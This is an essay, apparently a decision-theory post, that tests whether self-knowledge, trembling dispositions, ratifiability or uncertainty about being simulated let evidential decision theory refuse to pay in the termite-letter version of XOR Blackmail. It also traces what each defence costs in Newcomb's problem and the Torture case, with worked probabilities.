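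The termite letter is harder for EDT because it doesn't help the homeowner to start out almost certain that she will make the right choice and refuse. Even if only a one-in-a-million cosmic ray could make her pay, paying still has a well-defined value of −$1,000, provided that the predictor can also foresee the ray. She therefore prefers to pay.

A footnote by Yudkowsky and Soares seems to offer a way for the agent to become certain that she won't pay, without anyone indoctrinating her. They write that we can see the metatickle defence and Jeffrey's ratification procedure as methods that, in Newcomb's problem, push the agent's probability of one-boxing to zero, so that she takes both boxes. If ordinary deliberation can do this, perhaps it can also push her probability of paying the predictor to zero.

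In Huttegger's model, the agent's choice stops being strong evidence about the million before her probability of one-boxing falls to zero. With the termite letter, her choice never stops being strong evidence about the termites, because the conditional probabilities stay at 0 and 1 however long she deliberates.

Huttegger also describes what happens in Newcomb's problem if the conditional probabilities stay fixed while the agent's confidence in each act changes. One-boxing looks better at every stage, so the agent almost always ends up doing it. Likewise, paying always looks $999,000 better to the homeowner, so she keeps growing more confident that she will pay, even if she was 99.9% sure at first that she would refuse. She can remain certain of refusing only if she was certain from the start.

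Even certainty that she will refuse may not keep the homeowner from leaning towards paying. Where a conditional probability is undefined, Huttegger requires deliberation to proceed as it does when the act has an arbitrarily small probability. The probability of termites given payment is 0 whenever paying has a positive probability. If we extend this value to the case where she is certain that she will refuse, and so gives paying a probability of 0, her deliberation moves towards paying.

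A defender of Eells could object that an agent with perfect self-knowledge would know which act she was going to choose. If she still thinks that both are possible, the infallible predictor knows something about her decision that she doesn't. In Huttegger's terms, she doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity". This is a good objection to the claim that she pays even with perfect self-knowledge. If she knows everything about herself, she knows whether she will pay or refuse, and she acts as she expects to. Either way, her act is consistent with a version of EDT that ignores acts of zero probability. But Eells needs the theory to recommend refusing, and this version gives her no reason to be an agent who refuses rather than one who pays.

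### A predictor who sometimes makes mistakes

Casper says that the tickle defence fails when the correlation between act and outcome is perfect. It can also fail when the correlation is imperfect. Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor only to simplify the exposition, and they call substituting a fallible one a "trivial exercise". The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends on what causes the predictor's mistakes.

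Suppose that the prediction matches what the homeowner actually does 99% of the time, whether or not there are termites, and that this remains true whatever she learns about herself. Suppose also that 1% of houses have termites and that, before any letter comes, nothing she knows about herself affects this figure. Let L now mean only that the letter has arrived. For any R that leaves both acts possible, Bayes' rule gives

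P(T | pay, L, R) = (0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0001

P(T | refuse, L, R) = (0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.5

These are the same probabilities as for an agent who knows nothing about herself, so paying is still worth about −$1,100 and refusing −$500,000. Refusing also still fails the evidential test for ratifiability, because paying would be far better news even after she had decided to refuse.

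The crucial assumption is that the predictor stays 99% accurate whatever she knows about herself. Suppose she has decided to refuse, knows this, and considers what it would mean if she paid by accident. On this assumption, the predictor would have foreseen the accident 99 times out of 100. A predictor who had read her source code, like the researcher in Soares and Fallenstein's version, might know far more than she does about how she makes decisions, but wouldn't learn from the code that a cosmic ray was about to make her pay. A predictor who knew only what she was disposed to do would miss the accident.

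## Does self-knowledge help if the predictor reads only the agent's disposition?

A homeowner's disposition is her settled tendency to pay or refuse before she acts, and a tremble is a rare slip that makes her act against it. If the predictor can read only dispositions, the homeowner might be able to learn everything the predictor knows about her, which gives the tickle defence a better chance of working than it has when the letter is certain to be true.

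### Demski's argument

Abram Demski tried the tickle defence on Fallenstein's stock-market problem in 2014 and returned to the defence in a series of forum posts in 2017. Demski's new agent follows EDT but sometimes explores, picking an act at random instead of the one its policy recommends. It also knows its own policy, so it knows in advance what it will do unless it explores. Exploration gives every act at least a small probability, so the conditional probabilities that EDT needs are all defined.

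This agent knows that it departs from its policy only when it explores. If it performed an act that its policy doesn't recommend, it would learn that it had explored, but nothing new about the policy. Suppose the agent is in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy of itself that uses different random numbers. EDT agents usually cooperate with their copies, because cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Demski's agent defects, because it already knows the copy's policy and its own exploring is no evidence about whether the copy will explore. It also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can't foresee the random numbers.

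Demski saw this as a very strong form of the tickle defence, except when the predictor also foresees the random part. In that case, the act again gives the agent evidence about the prediction, and the agent takes one box. Demski also admitted that the argument was far from conclusive.

A similar idea appears in the forum post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, which uses "one-boxer" only as a label for what an agent turns out to do. If being a one-boxer were instead a built-in trait, the agent would probably know about it, and the tickle defence would apply.

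Demski's examples were Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and Death in Damascus. Extending the argument to XOR Blackmail is an inference, and the model below is only an illustration.

### The termite letter with trembles

Suppose the predictor reads the homeowner's disposition perfectly. The letter comes if she has no termites and is disposed to pay, or if she has termites and is disposed to refuse. She acts against her disposition 1% of the time, at random.

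Once the agent has the letter, she has termites if and only if she is disposed to refuse. If she knows her disposition, she knows whether she has termites, and her act gives her no further evidence about them. If she is disposed to pay, she has no termites, so paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs nothing. If she is disposed to refuse, she has termites, so she loses $1,001,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. Refusing is $1,000 better in both cases, so an EDT agent who knows her disposition refuses.

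If she doesn't know it, her act is evidence of what it is. Let *q* be her probability, after reading the letter, that she is disposed to pay. Then

P(T | pay, L) = 0.01(1 − q) / (0.01(1 − q) + 0.99q)

P(T | refuse, L) = 0.99(1 − q) / (0.99(1 − q) + 0.01q)

| Probability that she is disposed to pay | Value of paying | Value of refusing | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | −$1,000,901 | −$1,000,000 | Refusing |
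| 0.1% | −$910,836 | −$999,990 | Paying |
| 50% | −$11,000 | −$990,000 | Paying |
| 99.9% | −$1,010 | −$90,164 | Paying |
| 99.9999% | −$1,000 | −$99 | Refusing |

She refuses only if she is so sure of her disposition, whichever it is, that she sees at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong. Being 99.9% sure that she is disposed to refuse isn't nearly enough. If she then paid, she would conclude that there was a 9% chance she had been disposed to pay, and so a 9% chance that her house was sound, which is worth far more to her than $1,000.

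The letter also makes her less sure that she is disposed to refuse. If 1% of houses have termites, 99% of people disposed to pay get a letter, and 1% of people disposed to refuse do. If she was 99% sure beforehand that she was disposed to refuse, she is only 50% sure after reading it. For her to still be sure enough to refuse, her initial probability of being disposed to pay must have been at most about one in ten million.

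### Where deliberation leads

The last row of the table describes an agent who is practically certain that she is disposed to pay, so EDT recommends that she refuse. If she generally follows EDT's recommendations, this is a reason to doubt that she is disposed to pay. What happens next depends on how she learns about herself.

Suppose that whenever her calculation favours paying, she becomes surer that she is disposed to pay, and whenever it favours refusing, she becomes less sure. If she starts at 50%, paying looks $979,000 better, so *q* rises until it reaches about 99.999%, where the two acts look equally good. Above that, refusing would look better and *q* would fall back, so she settles there, still about 99% likely to pay. Skyrms's agent gets stuck in much the same way in Newcomb's problem.

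Refusal is also stable, because once *q* is below about 1 in 100,000, each calculation favours refusing and *q* shrinks further. But if *q* starts anywhere between the two thresholds, deliberation moves her towards paying.

The homeowner would do better if she learned about her disposition as Huttegger assumes, so that her act ceased to provide evidence whichever act looked better at the time. Refusing would eventually become the better act, and an agent who reliably followed EDT would discover that she was disposed to refuse. But this assumption is hard to justify here, because the homeowner learns her disposition largely by seeing where her own calculations lead, and from most starting points they lead towards paying.

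Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore repeat their complaint that EDT gets the right answer only when someone has indoctrinated the agent. The complaint is a little weaker in this model, because the agent doesn't have to find paying unimaginable. A committed refuser gives paying a probability of 1%, her chance of a tremble, and still prefers to refuse. But she has to begin almost certain that she is a refuser, and EDT doesn't explain where that confidence should come from.

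### If the predictor foresees a few trembles

Demski's exception for predictors who foresee the random part turns out to matter a great deal. Suppose the homeowner is completely certain that she is disposed to refuse, and the predictor foresees a fraction *f* of her trembles, whether or not there are termites. If she pays, either the predictor missed the tremble and wrote because she has termites, or the predictor foresaw it and wrote because she has none. With termites in 1% of houses,

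P(no termites | pay, L) = 0.99f / (0.99f + 0.01(1 − f))

This is greater than 0.001 once *f* is above about 1 in 100,000, and paying is then worth the $1,000. So the defence fails if the predictor catches more than about one tremble in 100,000, because even perfect knowledge of her disposition won't make the agent refuse. The threshold is this low partly because termites are rare. The predictor sends a letter to 99% of houses when it foresees payment, but to only 1% when it foresees refusal.

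Demski suggested a rule for making CDT agree with EDT when predictors foresee everything. The agent should treat an event as an effect of her act if learning of the event would change her probability for the act. The rule gives an odd result when the letter is certain to be true. Learning that she has termites would tell the homeowner that she is going to refuse, so she would treat the termites as an effect of refusing. A CDT agent who adopted the rule would also pay, which seems a good reason to reject it.

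### Is it still XOR Blackmail?

A critic can object that the disposition model changes the case. In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky describes the predictor as "known to be absolutely honest", and the letter is about what the owner will do, not what she is disposed to do. In the model, 1% of letters are false. A letter can be false if someone disposed to pay refuses by accident when her house has no termites, or if someone disposed to refuse pays when it does.

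The objection is correct about the original case, where the homeowner is certain that the letter is true and nothing she learns about herself can help. But self-knowledge can help against an honest predictor, because an honest predictor can still make a mistake. If the predictor wrote about her disposition instead of her act, every letter would be true, and a homeowner who knew her disposition would still refuse to pay.

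Critics of EDT who want the case to cover fallible predictors, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, also can't insist on an infallible one. If the predictor is right about 99% of acts regardless of what the agent knows about herself, she has the same reason to pay as before. If the predictor is right about 99% of acts only because the other 1% are trembles, she has no reason to pay once she knows her disposition. The predictor is equally accurate in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't determine what EDT recommends.

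### The cost in Newcomb's problem

Fallenstein remarked that the original blackmail works by the same mechanism that makes EDT agents take one box in Newcomb's problem. This shared mechanism helps explain why a defence against one also affects the other.

Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem also reads only dispositions, that the agent trembles 1% of the time, and that *q* is now her probability of being disposed to take one box. The million is more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing, and the difference depends on *q* exactly as the corresponding difference does in the termite problem. The amounts at stake are also the same, $1,000 against $1,000,000. So she takes both boxes at the same values of *q* at which she would refuse to pay.

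So someone who prefers EDT to CDT because EDT recommends one-boxing can't use this kind of self-knowledge to escape the blackmail and still get the million.

She might reply that if impulses sometimes override her conclusions, she should think of herself as choosing a conclusion rather than an act. Concluding that she should take one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so this reply restores one-boxing, but it also restores paying. Once she has the letter, being disposed to pay means that she has no termites and loses $990 on average, allowing for trembles, while being disposed to refuse means that she has termites and loses about $1,000,010.

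An agent could do even worse, missing the million and also paying the blackmailer. If she is certain that she is disposed to take both boxes, and the predictor foresees one tremble in 10,000, taking one box would raise her probability of the million by only 0.0001. That is worth $100, so she takes both. But if she is certain that she is disposed to refuse the blackmailer, paying after the letter arrives still raises her probability of a sound house by about 0.01. That is worth $9,800, so she pays.

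### Ratifiability and the Torture case

Isaacs and Levinstein face a similar defence of EDT in their Torture case, where a prisoner can pay $1 to rig a warning light. If he pays, he may have seen green before red, and his chance of torture would then be 50% instead of 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying.

They concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change this verdict. Suppose the prisoner has decided to pay, and that he decides the same way in each round but a slip in one round doesn't carry over to the other. He can already infer from his decision that, if he saw red earlier, he probably rigged the light. If he slips and doesn't pay this time, that doesn't change what the light in front of him indicates, and he keeps his dollar. Paying is therefore not ratifiable, while refusing is.

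Isaacs and Levinstein say that their target is classic EDT anyway. They worry about requirements that forbid every act, and Demski responds by letting agents randomise. If an opponent tries to match an agent's choice of heads or tails, for example, neither choice is ratifiable, but choosing at random with equal chances is. Randomising makes the requirement more usable, but it doesn't stop an EDT agent from paying when the predictor can foresee her slips.

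The concession weakens their claim that Torture is better evidence against EDT than XOR Blackmail. The prisoner only has to predict his own decision, and a defence based on self-knowledge should work best there, since nobody in the story knows more about that decision than he could find out. In XOR Blackmail the letter is certain to be true, so EDT can't use this defence.

### If the homeowner might be a simulation

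Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, proposes a defence based on the agent's uncertainty about whether she is real or simulated. If someone predicts her by simulating her, the simulated agent must be unable to tell that she is simulated, or the simulation wouldn't serve its purpose. The real agent therefore can't be sure that she is real. Treutlein argues that this makes the reasoning of decision theories "more updateless", meaning closer to choosing a policy before the letter arrives. Soares had asked for something similar, but Treutlein's agent needs only this uncertainty and doesn't have to ignore a letter she can see.

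*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines the same approach for CDT. In that approach, an agent can influence only her physical choice or only the prediction, depending on which copy she is. An EDT agent can treat her act as evidence about what both copies do.

To see how this might work for the termite letter, suppose that the predictor always simulates the homeowner reading it once, and then sends a real letter if the rule allows. Only the real letters have to be true. The number of times that she reads the letter now depends on her policy:

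| | She pays | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Termites (1%) | Simulation only | Simulation and reality |
| No termites (99%) | Simulation and reality | Simulation only |

Philosophers disagree about what she should conclude from seeing the letter. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, which Isaacs and Levinstein discuss as a threat to their own argument, she learns only that she reads such a letter at least once. This was certain to happen, so her probability of termites stays at 1% whatever she does. If she cares about the real homeowner's money, paying is worth −$10,990 and refusing −$10,000, as before any letter arrived, so she refuses.

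The self-indication assumption gives the opposite result. Under it, she gives more weight to a possibility the more often someone in her position reads the letter. Her probability of termites is then about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses. Paying is worth about −$6,000 and refusing −$19,800, so she pays.

The Relevance Limiting Thesis is therefore very useful to EDT, since it also blocks the argument for paying in Torture. But Isaacs and Levinstein describe a variation that makes the thesis look implausible. The captors replace each green flash with two greens and a red, and each red flash with one green and two reds. The prisoner is sure to see both colours, so the thesis implies that neither colour is evidence about whether he will be tortured.

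The choice between such views matters less in *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, where the agent can see what is in both boxes. If the predictor always runs two simulations, the post gives her a two-thirds probability of being simulated on either standard view it considers. It argues that EDT and CDT agents would then both take one box, because a simulated agent who does so can increase the real agent's payoff a thousandfold. With the termite letter, the number of times the letter is read depends on what the agent does, so the disagreement between the views can't be avoided.

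Treutlein's approach at least doesn't force an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since taking one box is good news whether she is real or simulated. But it requires a predictor who simulates her. Casper notes that in problems of this type, the agent has to be convinced that more than one instance of her may exist, and a predictor who relied on her past behaviour would give her no reason to think so.

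She also has to care what happens to the real homeowner even if she is the simulation. Suppose instead that each copy cares only about her own money and a simulated copy has none to lose. Even on the Relevance Limiting Thesis, she then pays if she divides her probability equally between the copies in any world that contains both, because paying is worth about −$500 and refusing −$5,000.
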